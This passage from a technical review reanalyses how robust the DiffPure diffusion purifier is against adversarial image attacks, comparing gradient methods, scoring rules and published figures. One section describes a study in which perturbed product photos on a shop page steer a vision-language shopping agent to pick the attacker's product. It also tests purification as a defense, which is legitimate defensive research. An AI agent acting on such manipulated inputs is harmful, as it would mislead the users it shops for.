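| Kassis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, 10 steps | Exact | 256 | 48.05% |
| Dou and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, 200 steps | Exact | 512 | 42.20% |
| Lee and Kim | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps | Surrogate | 512 | 38.71% |
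| Kang and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DiffAttack, 100 steps | Adjoint | 512 stated | 28.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffAttack, 100 steps | Adjoint | 512 stated | 31.25% |
| Kang and colleagues | ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffAttack, 100 steps | Adjoint | 512 stated | 32.81% |
| Dou and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | PGD, 200 steps | Exact | 512 | 30.15% |

Most of these attacks average 20 gradients per step. Liu and colleagues' shorter attack averages 10, and Kassis and colleagues average 128.

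### Changing only the gradient

In the cleanest comparison, Lee and Kim gave PGD the same number of steps and EOT samples and changed only how the gradient was computed. Robust accuracy was 74.38 ± 1.03% with the adjoint method and 46.84 ± 1.44% with ordinary backpropagation through the shorter surrogate process. The difference is about 141 of the 512 images, far too many to be due to chance. The adjoint score is close to the 75.91% that Nie and colleagues got from their own PGD attack, so the two groups were probably testing much the same system.

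Other purifiers did worse when tested the same way. GDMP fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% when Lee and Kim used the surrogate. DISCO, which predicts a clean colour for each pixel from its surroundings, fell from 47.18% to zero when they backpropagated through the whole defense.

### Why PGD beat AutoAttack

AutoAttack is usually a stricter test than PGD, but with surrogate gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD. With adjoint gradients, AutoAttack was the stricter test and had given Nie and colleagues their lowest score.

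AutoAttack probably did worse than PGD because it stops at the first wrong label. DiffPure's labels vary from run to run, so a perturbation that works once can fail on most other runs. Kang and colleagues make this point about their own attack, which keeps optimizing images after they have been misclassified. PGD also continues until its last step. It had twice as many steps as AutoAttack in Lee and Kim's tests, which may account for some of the gap.

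How DiffPure compares with adversarial training depends on the attack. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in Lee and Kim's comparison is a 2021 network from Gowal and colleagues. It scores 63.38% under AutoAttack, about the same as DiffPure's 63.60%, but 66.01% under PGD, 19 points more than DiffPure. Across both network sizes, the six adversarially trained models score between 65% and 70% under PGD.

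Judged by each defense's lowest score, DiffPure trails by 16.5 points on the smaller network. The choice of images gives DiffPure's score a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too small to explain the gap. On the larger network, DiffPure trails the best rival that uses no extra data by 15 points using Lee and Kim's score for DiffPure, and by 24 points using the score from Dou and colleagues.

The pattern is similar on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Lee and Kim measured 34.30% robust accuracy for DiffPure at 8/255, using $t^*=0.075$, and Dou and colleagues list 39.70%. The best adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's table had 60.90% accuracy under AutoAttack.

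### The $\ell_2$ results are less certain

Under Lee and Kim's PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 79.45% on the smaller network and 82.97% on the larger one. The first figure is slightly higher than the 78.58% in the DiffPure paper, so the better gradients do not seem to have made the attack stronger here.

A weak PGD attack may help explain DiffPure's high score in the $\ell_2$ tests. AutoAttack works well on adversarially trained networks, which are deterministic. These networks scored 3 to 4 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack in the $\ell_\infty$ tests, but 6 to 8 points higher in the $\ell_2$ tests, which suggests that the $\ell_2$ version of PGD was weak. Lee and Kim give a single PGD step size, 0.007. If that was the length of an $\ell_2$ step, the 20 steps they used on the adversarially trained networks could move an image by at most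 0.14, well short of the limit. DiffPure faced 200 steps, enough to reach the limit, so this can't fully explain its high score.

Kang and colleagues report lower figures at the same limit, 64.06% and 70.31%. On the smaller network, their figure is 15 points below Lee and Kim's. The best adversarially trained network of the same size keeps about 79% under AutoAttack at this limit, so DiffPure is unlikely to be better than adversarial training here, but it is unclear how far behind it is.

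### DiffAttack

As mentioned earlier, Kang and colleagues added a second loss to the usual classification loss, which pushes partly denoised images away from equally noisy versions of the input. The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the input after noising to time $t$, $x'_t$ is the image when denoising returns to time $t$, and $d$ is the distance between them. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. On CIFAR-10, the attack left DiffPure with scores of 46.88% and 45.31% at a limit of 8/255, and 71.88% and 75.00% at 4/255.

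Kang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the added loss should work. Let $q_t$ and $q'_t$ be the distributions of $x_t$ and $x'_t$ for an attacked image. The theorem bounds the total variation distance between them, which measures how different two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$D_{TV}(q_t,q'_t)\le\tfrac12\sqrt{E_s+C_1}+\sqrt{2-2e^{-C_2\|\delta\|^2}}+\epsilon_{re}$$

$E_s$ is the score network's error on attacked images, $\epsilon_{re}$ is the reconstruction error on clean ones, and $C_2=1/\big(8(1-\alpha(t))\big)$. The inequality is meant to show that driving the two distributions apart forces the score network's error up. But for a full-size CIFAR-10 perturbation, with $\|\delta\|=3.48$, the middle term is about 1.41 at $t=0.1$ and no smaller at earlier times. The left side cannot exceed 1, so the inequality holds for any score network, and only experiments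 can justify the added loss.

Kang and colleagues probably attacked fewer images in those experiments than the 512 they report. All nine of their DiffPure scores in the main comparisons are multiples of 1/64, but with 512 images only about one score in eight would be a multiple of 1/64 by chance. If they used 64 images, the 46.88% score has a standard error of 6.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 59%.

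### Better gradients or a better loss?

Kassis and colleagues argue that accurate gradients are enough and that DiffAttack's extra loss is unnecessary. They attacked DiffPure using exact gradients, the ordinary AutoAttack losses and only 10 optimization steps, then purified each finished attack image once. Robust accuracy was 48.05%, or 123 of 256 images. DiffAttack's 46.88% is about one percentage point lower, a difference too small to be meaningful with samples of this size.

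This shows that an attack can do about as well without the extra loss, but it doesn't explain why DiffAttack worked. According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffAttack still used the adjoint method on DiffPure. If so, better gradients can't account for its 24-point improvement over the original evaluation. Perhaps the extra loss made up for the adjoint's errors, since gradients from its terms near $t^*$ pass back through fewer denoising steps to reach the input. DiffAttack also kept attacking images it had already broken, which may also have helped. Kang and colleagues took the 70.64% baseline from the DiffPure paper, so their main comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

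A better test is to add the loss to an attack that already has exact gradients. Kassis and colleagues did this with several purifications per image. The loss made no difference to DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and weakened the attack on ImageNet. They are probably right that, in practice, someone who can compute exact gradients should leave the loss out.

Another of Kassis and colleagues' comparisons is less convincing. They compare their score of 48.05% with 62.11%, which they give as Liu and colleagues' score for DiffPure with exact gradients, and blame the 14-point difference on faults in the earlier gradients. But 62.11% was the score of Liu and colleagues' retrained purifier. Unmodified DiffPure scored 48.93% under Liu and colleagues' longer attack, within a point of the new result, so the length of the attack could explain the gap. Faulty gradients may still have contributed, because Kassis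 and colleagues also got a much lower score than Liu's group when both used 20 steps and a stricter scoring rule.

They also report that exact gradients beat the surrogate process by 0.23 points, with robust accuracy of 48.05% compared with 48.28%. But Lee and Kim's average was 46.84 ± 1.44%, and 48.28% is the top of that range. Compared with the average, exact gradients did 1.2 points worse, which is again within sampling error. The two results are also not directly comparable, because the surrogate attack used 20 times as many steps. Exact gradients had a clearer advantage on GDMP, where robust accuracy was 19.53%, compared with 24.06% for the surrogate.

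Kassis and colleagues report a much lower robust accuracy, 35.16%, for DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16 and one sample per evaluation. Their attack runs for up to 100 steps, testing a fresh purification of the image at each step and stopping at the first wrong label. Because this gives each image many chances to be misclassified, the score isn't comparable with those in the table.

### Which differences are larger than chance

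For the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, four estimates lie within about two points of each other: 46.84%, 46.88%, 48.05% and 48.93%. Their standard errors range from 1.6 points for 1,024 images to 6.2 for 64, so the estimates are statistically indistinguishable. The agreement is reassuring because the groups wrote different code and used three kinds of gradient. However, each attack has a weakness, such as approximate gradients or only 10 steps, so a test that combined exact gradients with many samples and many steps could produce an estimate below 47%.

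Liu and colleagues' two scores differ by more than chance would explain. The longer attack succeeded on about 72 more of the 1,024 images. An evaluation with 20 steps and 10 EOT samples can therefore overstate DiffPure's robustness by several percentage points, even if its gradients are exact.

The estimates for the larger WideResNet-70-16 are further apart. Lee and Kim report 51.13%, while Dou and colleagues report 42.20%, a difference of 8.9 points, or nearly three standard errors. Exact gradients probably account for part of this gap, since they outperformed the surrogate by 4.3 points in the majority-vote test described earlier. The rest may come from different implementations, since standard accuracy on clean images also differs, at 90.43% for Lee and Kim's version of DiffPure and 92.50% for Dou and colleagues' version.

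### ImageNet

With a ResNet-50, Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 38.71 ± 0.96% for DiffPure and 39.11% for the best adversarially trained rival, a difference of two images out of 512. DiffPure's standard accuracy was much higher, 71.48% against 63.86%, so on these numbers it would be a reasonable choice for a defender with enough computing power.

Lee and Kim's attack used only 20 steps, a tenth of the number on CIFAR-10, because they had to limit computation. They estimate that even on CIFAR-10, a full attack through 30 network calls would take almost ten days on one A100 GPU. Twenty steps can be enough against an ordinary network, whose gradients contain no random noise, but a longer attack on DiffPure would probably have found more successful perturbations, as Liu and colleagues' did on CIFAR-10.

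The lower estimates also suggest that DiffPure is less robust than first reported, but they have problems too. Robust accuracy under DiffAttack was 28.13%, 31.25% and 32.81%, which is 10 to 13 points below the original results for the same classifiers. If each figure comes from 64 images, the 95% interval for the first is 17% to 39%, which includes Lee and Kim's result. Dou and colleagues list 30.15% under the strongest of the three attacks, which uses 200 steps and exact gradients, but for a different classifier, a ResNet-101. DiffPure's robust accuracy on ImageNet is therefore probably closer to 30% than to 40%, and it is unlikely to still match adversarial training under a full-length attack.

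The low robust accuracy doesn't seem to be due to a poorly chosen noise level. Kang and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 at four diffusion timesteps, and robust accuracy was 12.46% at $t^*=0.05$, 24.62% at 0.1, 28.13% at 0.15 and 26.83% at 0.2. Nie and colleagues had chosen 0.15, the best of these settings.

### How purifiers from 2026 test themselves

Nguyen et al. and Dou et al. both test their purifiers against PGD+EOT and AutoAttack. NADD, from Nguyen et al., adds more noise than DiffPure and steers the denoising toward images close enough to the input to keep its content but far enough away that the perturbation doesn't return. It takes few enough denoising steps that Nguyen et al. could backpropagate through all of them. AMRM-Pure, from Dou et al., uses a model that fills in hidden patches of an image. Perturbations make the reconstructions worse, so the purifier adjusts the image until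 they improve. The strongest version also trains the model with a classification loss.

The next table compares their results with DiffPure and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, all with a WideResNet-28-10.

| Defense | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, tested by Lee and Kim | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim's eight-pass purifier | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| NADD | 59.52% | 71.09% |
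| AMRM-Pure, strongest version | 62.13% | 75.83% |
| Adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues | 66.01% | 63.38% |

All four purifiers score 12 to 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. They match or beat the adversarially trained network under AutoAttack but trail it under PGD. If each defense is judged by the lower of its two scores, AMRM-Pure is about level with adversarial training and NADD is about 4 points behind.

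Dou and colleagues cite earlier findings that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models, and they use PGD to compare purifiers with each other. They switch to AutoAttack for the comparison with adversarial training, where their method leads the best of three rivals (63.35%) by more than 12 points. The lead disappears if their method's PGD score is used instead. That score is hard to interpret because each purification step moves the image by the sign of a gradient. The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute to estimate how the purifier will respond to a change in the image, and the score depends on how good the substitute is.

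NADD's ImageNet record of 44.23% has a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 38.71% for DiffPure, but Lee and Kim had measured both figures with 20 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored nearly 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. If the 44.23% really comes from AutoAttack, the different attack alone could explain NADD's 2-point lead over Lee and Kim's purifier.

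These papers also add less evidence about DiffPure than they appear to, because some of their scores come from earlier papers. Nguyen and colleagues copied its CIFAR-10 scores from Lee and Kim too, and misprinted 63.60% as 63.06%. The CIFAR-10 baseline in *AMRM-Pure* probably comes from the paper on ADBM, the retrained purifier mentioned earlier, because the scores for DiffPure and ADBM are both rounded to one decimal place and are for a larger classifier than most of the other rows. ADBM scores 47.70% there, 5.5 points more than DiffPure. Dou and colleagues list 38.02% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 instead of the larger classifier.

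The adversarially trained models in these comparisons are also old. None of the CIFAR-10 models is newer than 2023, and three of the four that Nguyen and colleagues use on ImageNet date from 2019 and 2020. A purifier that beats them may still be worse than the best adversarially trained models available in 2026, and DiffPure may trail those by more than these comparisons suggest.

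## Tests with repeated purification and other kinds of change

The main scores in the previous section come from purifying each finished attack image once. Over hundreds of images, the effect of the random noise mostly averages out, so the score is a fair estimate of how often a single submission succeeds. But the result for any one image could differ if it were purified again.

Suppose two defenses both have 90% robust accuracy. One always mislabels the same tenth of the images, and the other mislabels every image a tenth of the time. Trying again is useless against the defense with fixed mistakes. Against the random one, ten independent tries succeed at least once with probability

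$$1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$$

and fifty tries succeed more than 99% of the time. A test with one purification per image can't distinguish these two defenses.

### Which rule fits which system

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, introduced worst-of-N scoring, in which a single failure breaks an image, for diffusion purifiers. If each of the $N$ purifications of image $j$ fails with probability $p_j$, the expected score over $S$ images is

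$$\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^{S}(1-p_j)^N$$

This rule fits systems where an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Wang and colleagues give the example of logins, such as face recognition that allows five attempts. Kassis and colleagues add spam and phishing filters that keep no record of earlier submissions, so an attacker can try any number of times.

$N$ should be at least the number of tries the system allows. Wang and colleagues prove that the usual estimate, which puts the observed failure rate into the formula above, is too optimistic on average when $N$ is no larger than the number of tries. With a true failure rate of 0.1 and one test purification ($N = 1$), the estimated chance of surviving ten tries is 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.9, while the true chance is 0.35.

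Taking a majority vote over several purifications changes the defense as well as the scoring, because DiffPure as published purifies each image only once. The vote suits a defender with enough computing power for the extra purifications. If each purification independently fails with probability 0.1, more than half of ten will fail in only about one vote in 6,800, so an attacker gains little by retrying.

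Voting does not help with images that the system usually gets wrong. If each purification fails with probability 0.6 and every failure gives the same wrong label, a majority vote over 128 purifications is wrong about 99% of the time.

Worst-of-N scoring also penalizes clean images. Wang and colleagues purified unattacked CIFAR-10 images ten times each. On average, 90.98% of the labels were correct, but only 76.56% of the images got the right label all ten times. DiffPure's randomness alone therefore lowered the score by about 14 points. This is a weakness in a system that allows retries, but it isn't evidence that adversarial perturbations work. A worst-of-ten score under attack should be compared with 76.56% rather than with standard accuracy.

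The rule also counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker. But an attacker trying to log in as another person needs one particular wrong label, which is harder to get.

### DiffHammer

Wang and colleagues tested 512 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-70-16. They purified each image ten times at every attack step, for up to 150 steps, and kept the lowest score from any step. To save time, they lengthened DiffPure's denoising steps, so their version made 20 network calls per purification instead of 100.

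DiffHammer is designed to address a possible weakness of EOT. Suppose one perturbation breaks half of the purifications and a very different one breaks the other half. Averaging gradients can lead to a compromise between the two that might break neither half. DiffHammer instead estimates which purifications a single perturbation could break together and gives their gradients more weight. It also saves computation by averaging the classifier's gradients before sending the result back through one representative purification.

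The table shows the results at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255.

| Attack on DiffPure | Average over ten purifications | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA with EOT | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| AutoAttack with DiffAttack's extra loss | 57.60% | 33.79% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

The scoring rule affects the result about as much as the attack does. Under DiffHammer, scoring by the worst of ten purification runs instead of the average lowers the score by 20 points, to 22.66%. With 512 images, the standard error of that figure is 1.9 points.

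For 46.3% of the images, some of the ten purifications succeeded and others failed, but the failures were spread very unevenly across images. On average, 42.54% of purifications failed. If every image had the same chance of failing, almost none would have survived all ten purifications, but more than a fifth did.

The worst-of-ten score was higher for smaller perturbations, at 35.16% for $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 and 41.41% for $\ell_2$ 0.5. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognized ImageNet classes, it was 31.25% at $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, but the purifier used a diffusion timestep of 0.05, a third of DiffPure's ImageNet setting.

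Wang and colleagues also put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network that had 60.0% robust accuracy alone. With purification, accuracy fell to about 52% on average and 35% under worst-of-ten scoring. The network alone gives the same answer to the same image every time, so its score is the same under either rule. In a system that allows ten tries, adding DiffPure would therefore have lowered robust accuracy by about 25 points.

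As described earlier, DiffHammer's code contained a gradient fault, so a corrected attack could do better.

### DiffBreak

Kassis and colleagues repeated these tests with exact gradients and added majority voting. They ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps on 256 images per dataset, with ten purifications per step on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limits were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

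| Dataset and classifier | Clean, one purification | Clean, majority vote | Attacked, worst of N | Attacked, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.06% | 91.02% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 74.22% | 77.02% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 77.34% | 21.09% | 32.81% |

These attacked scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points from the choice of images alone. The clean scores in the first column come from a single purification, so comparing them with the worst-of-N scores exaggerates the attack's effect.

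These scores are also stricter than their names suggest, because the attack stops at the first step that succeeds. An image that survives all 100 steps on CIFAR-10 has been purified 1,000 times. The majority-vote test also includes a new vote at every step, and an image counts as broken if the majority is wrong at any of them.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Take an image that fails in 30% of purifications, and suppose the attack never manages to raise that rate. More than half of ten purifications will fail in about 4.7% of votes. Over 100 independent votes, at least one goes wrong with probability

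$$1-(1-0.047)^{100}\approx0.99$$

The test would almost certainly count this image as broken, although a single fresh vote would classify it correctly about 95% of the time. The 39.45% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for an attacker who can submit every version of the image to the real system, but it is probably too low for an attacker who can submit only one finished image.

Kassis and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They ran 20 attack steps against a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, purified each finished image 20 times, and counted the attack as successful if the classifier got any of the purified copies wrong. Robust accuracy was 30.86%, or 79 of 256 images. They had measured 48.05% on the same classifier with one purification per finished image, but that attack used fewer steps and more EOT samples.

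They list 56.25% as Liu and colleagues' result under the same 20-purification rule and attribute the 25-point difference to better gradients. That comparison looks doubtful because Liu's group had measured 55.96% for DiffPure with a single purification, and requiring 20 correct purifications should have lowered the score considerably. The 56.25% may come from a different attack or a modified purifier.

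Adding purifications per step lowers the worst-of-N score only up to a point. On the WideResNet-70-16, the score was 35.16% with one purification per step, 17.19% with ten and 17.58% with 128. About a sixth of the images were thus classified correctly after every one of more than 12,000 purifications during the attack. DiffPure seems to protect those images reliably, at least against this attack.

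Kassis and colleagues also reran DiffHammer's strategy with corrected gradients. It reached a worst-of-ten score of 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for ordinary AutoAttack, and a majority-vote score of 38.28%, compared with 39.45%. They attribute such worst-of-ten differences to random variation, but the 7-point gap here is 18 images, more than two standard errors. Concentrating on the most vulnerable purifications may therefore help when one failure is enough, but offer little advantage against a majority vote. On GDMP the same strategy gave no advantage under worst-of-ten scoring and did 9 points worse under voting, so it isn't a generally stronger attack.

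### Smooth changes under a perceptual limit

Standard $\ell_\infty$ attacks can change neighbouring pixels very differently. Kassis and colleagues also tested low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across the image. They capped the perceptual distance LPIPS instead of the change to each colour value. LPIPS compares two images using a neural network's internal features and is meant to approximate human judgments of similarity.

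Even with majority voting, DiffPure's robust accuracy in this test was about 3% for both CIFAR-10 classifiers (128 purifications per vote) and zero for all three ImageNet classifiers (eight per vote).

A plausible reason is that the added noise barely hides a smooth change, and that natural photographs also contain plenty of gradual variation. This also made colour tints hard to remove.

These scores can't be compared directly with the $\ell_\infty$ results, because a smooth change can stay within a perceptual limit while moving many colour values by more than 8 levels. The drop from 39% to 3% therefore reflects both a different kind of change and a different limit, and nobody has separated their effects.

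It is also unclear whether other defenses would do better. Kassis and colleagues tested one adversarially trained classifier with DiffPure in front of it and measured 0.78% robust accuracy, but they did not report the classifier's robust accuracy without DiffPure. An adversarially trained network might fail just as badly, since it too is designed for a different kind of change.

How noticeable the changes are depends on the LPIPS limit of 0.05. Kassis and colleagues took this value from earlier work on image watermarks and image matching. They show example pictures but did not run a new study with human viewers.

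In tests, StAdv, the attack that bends an image, could also defeat DiffPure when DiffPure used majority voting. The attack visibly damaged ImageNet pictures, but the damage was hard to see on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. DiffPure's 55.0% accuracy against StAdv in the 2022 benchmark would therefore probably be lower against an attacker with exact gradients.

### Web pages read by AI agents

Some AI agents shop or browse by looking at a screenshot of a web page and choosing what to click. Anyone who supplies a picture for the page can try to influence that choice. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues tested whether purifying the page first would protect such an agent.

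The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes both images and text. It received a 960-by-540-pixel shop page with five products and had to pick the one requested. The attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The changes were limited to $\ell_\infty$ 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so they were visible, but two annotators could still recognize the products.

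The purifier most like DiffPure added noise up to a fixed diffusion timestep of 0.2 and denoised with an unconditional ImageNet diffusion model. Unlike DiffPure, it took two denoising steps and used a deterministic sampler. It also worked on overlapping tiles of the page at full resolution, because shrinking the page to the model's usual 256 by 256 pixels would have made small details unreadable. A related purifier lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points when it resized the images, and by 4.0 points at full resolution.

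An unaware attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, while an aware attacker knew the defense and computed gradients through it for the page being attacked. For the unaware attacker, Lin and colleagues scored each page on the most successful of eight perturbations. Without any defense, at least one of the eight made the agent pick the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages.

The table gives the results on the 60 attacked pages, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The clean results come from 200 pages.

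| Defense | Points lost on clean pages | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier, $t=0.2$ | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.5) | 85.0% (75.0 to 93.3) | 50.8% (38.3 to 63.3) |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.5) | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) |
| Gaussian noise, 16 levels | 3.4 (0.3 to 6.8) | 39.6% (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1% (5.0 to 20.0) |

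Against an attacker unaware of the defense, the purifier did far better than the simpler defenses, and its interval doesn't overlap with theirs. It also worked well in two other tests, with accuracy of 79.5% (74.4 to 84.2) on 273 attacked pages with different products and 78.3% (66.7 to 88.3) with an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Much stronger JPEG compression, at quality 10, reached 68.3% but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points.

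DiffPure's simple design, which uses a fixed timestep for every image, again did well. Against attackers unaware of the defense, a timestep of 0.175 kept 75.0% accuracy, while SSNI, which adjusts the noise to each image, kept 56.7%. Both lowered accuracy on clean pages by the same amount. SSNI estimated nearly the same noise level for smoothly perturbed photos as for clean ones, so it added too little noise to the attacked pages.

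Five of the eight unaware perturbations were smooth and low-frequency. Even at a timestep of 0.4, most of their energy typically remained after purification, but the agent still chose correctly on 81.7% of the pages at that setting. A smooth change that survives purification can still fail if the attacker did not design it for the purified image, which may explain why these results differ so much from those of Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency test.

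When the attacker knew about the purifier, accuracy fell by 34 points to 50.8%. Lin and colleagues describe this figure as an upper bound, and their own checks suggest that a better attack would lower it. On 20 pages, they tripled the number of attack steps and added a restart, which reduced the purifier's accuracy from 95.0% to 80.0%, a drop of 15 points (interval 2.5 to 30.0). On another ten pages, the purifier still had 35% accuracy when the attacker could change each colour value by half its range. An attacker with that much freedom could nearly erase the photo and add a faint picture of the requested product, so the attack probably missed many changes that would have worked.

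The confidence intervals account only for which pages were sampled, so if the attack was weak, the true accuracy against a determined attacker could be below 38.3%.

### What still favours the defense

A defender can recover some robustness by purifying an image several times and taking a vote among the resulting classifications. In Kassis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, robust accuracy rose from 35.16% with one purification per decision to 39.45% with ten and 47.7% with 128. Accuracy on clean images rose too, from 89.06% to 92.19%. The gain with 128 purifications came even though the attack on that version used more EOT samples and so had more precise gradients. Part of the gain arises because a vote is less likely than a single classification to be wrong by chance during the 100 attack steps.

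A GPU can process several purifications together, so the time voting takes grows more slowly than the number of purifications. On an A100, one CIFAR-10 purification took 5.3 seconds, ten took 6.5 and 128 took 26.5. The saving is smaller for ImageNet's larger images, where one purification took about 7 seconds and eight, the most that fit in the GPU's memory at once, took 25. Even with 128 votes, DiffPure remains well below the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which need no purification. Wang and colleagues point out that voting makes a random defense behave more like a deterministic one, which may lose some of the benefit of randomness.

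DiffPure also makes attacks slow. A single attack step on CIFAR-10 took about 17 seconds with ten purifications and 53 seconds with 128, so a full 100-step attack would take about 28 or 88 minutes per image. On ImageNet, where Kassis and colleagues averaged 16 gradients per step, a full attack would take about four hours per image. This could discourage someone who wants to attack thousands of images.

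The computing time an attack takes is a weak deterrent against someone who needs only a few adversarial images. Attackers can prepare images in advance and reuse one that works reliably, but the defender has to purify every image that arrives. With 128 votes, a full attack takes about 200 times as long as one defended prediction, so if fewer than one image in 200 is an attack, the defender uses more computing time than the attackers do. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a study of image compression as a defense, cautions that a defense is not robust just because its gradients are hard to compute.

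The strongest remaining argument for DiffPure is that it protects against attackers who don't know about the purifier, as many real attackers may not. In the 2022 benchmark, perturbations made for the classifier alone had no apparent effect on DiffPure's accuracy, and in the shop-page study DiffPure gave substantial protection even against much larger changes. The protection weakens if attackers guess that the system uses a diffusion purifier, because perturbations made against one such purifier can also work against others, as in the transfer tests described earlier.

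Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers could keep part of the random denoising process private, so that an attacker's gradients would match those of the real system less closely. They do not test this idea, and they warn that such a design would have to avoid gradient masking.
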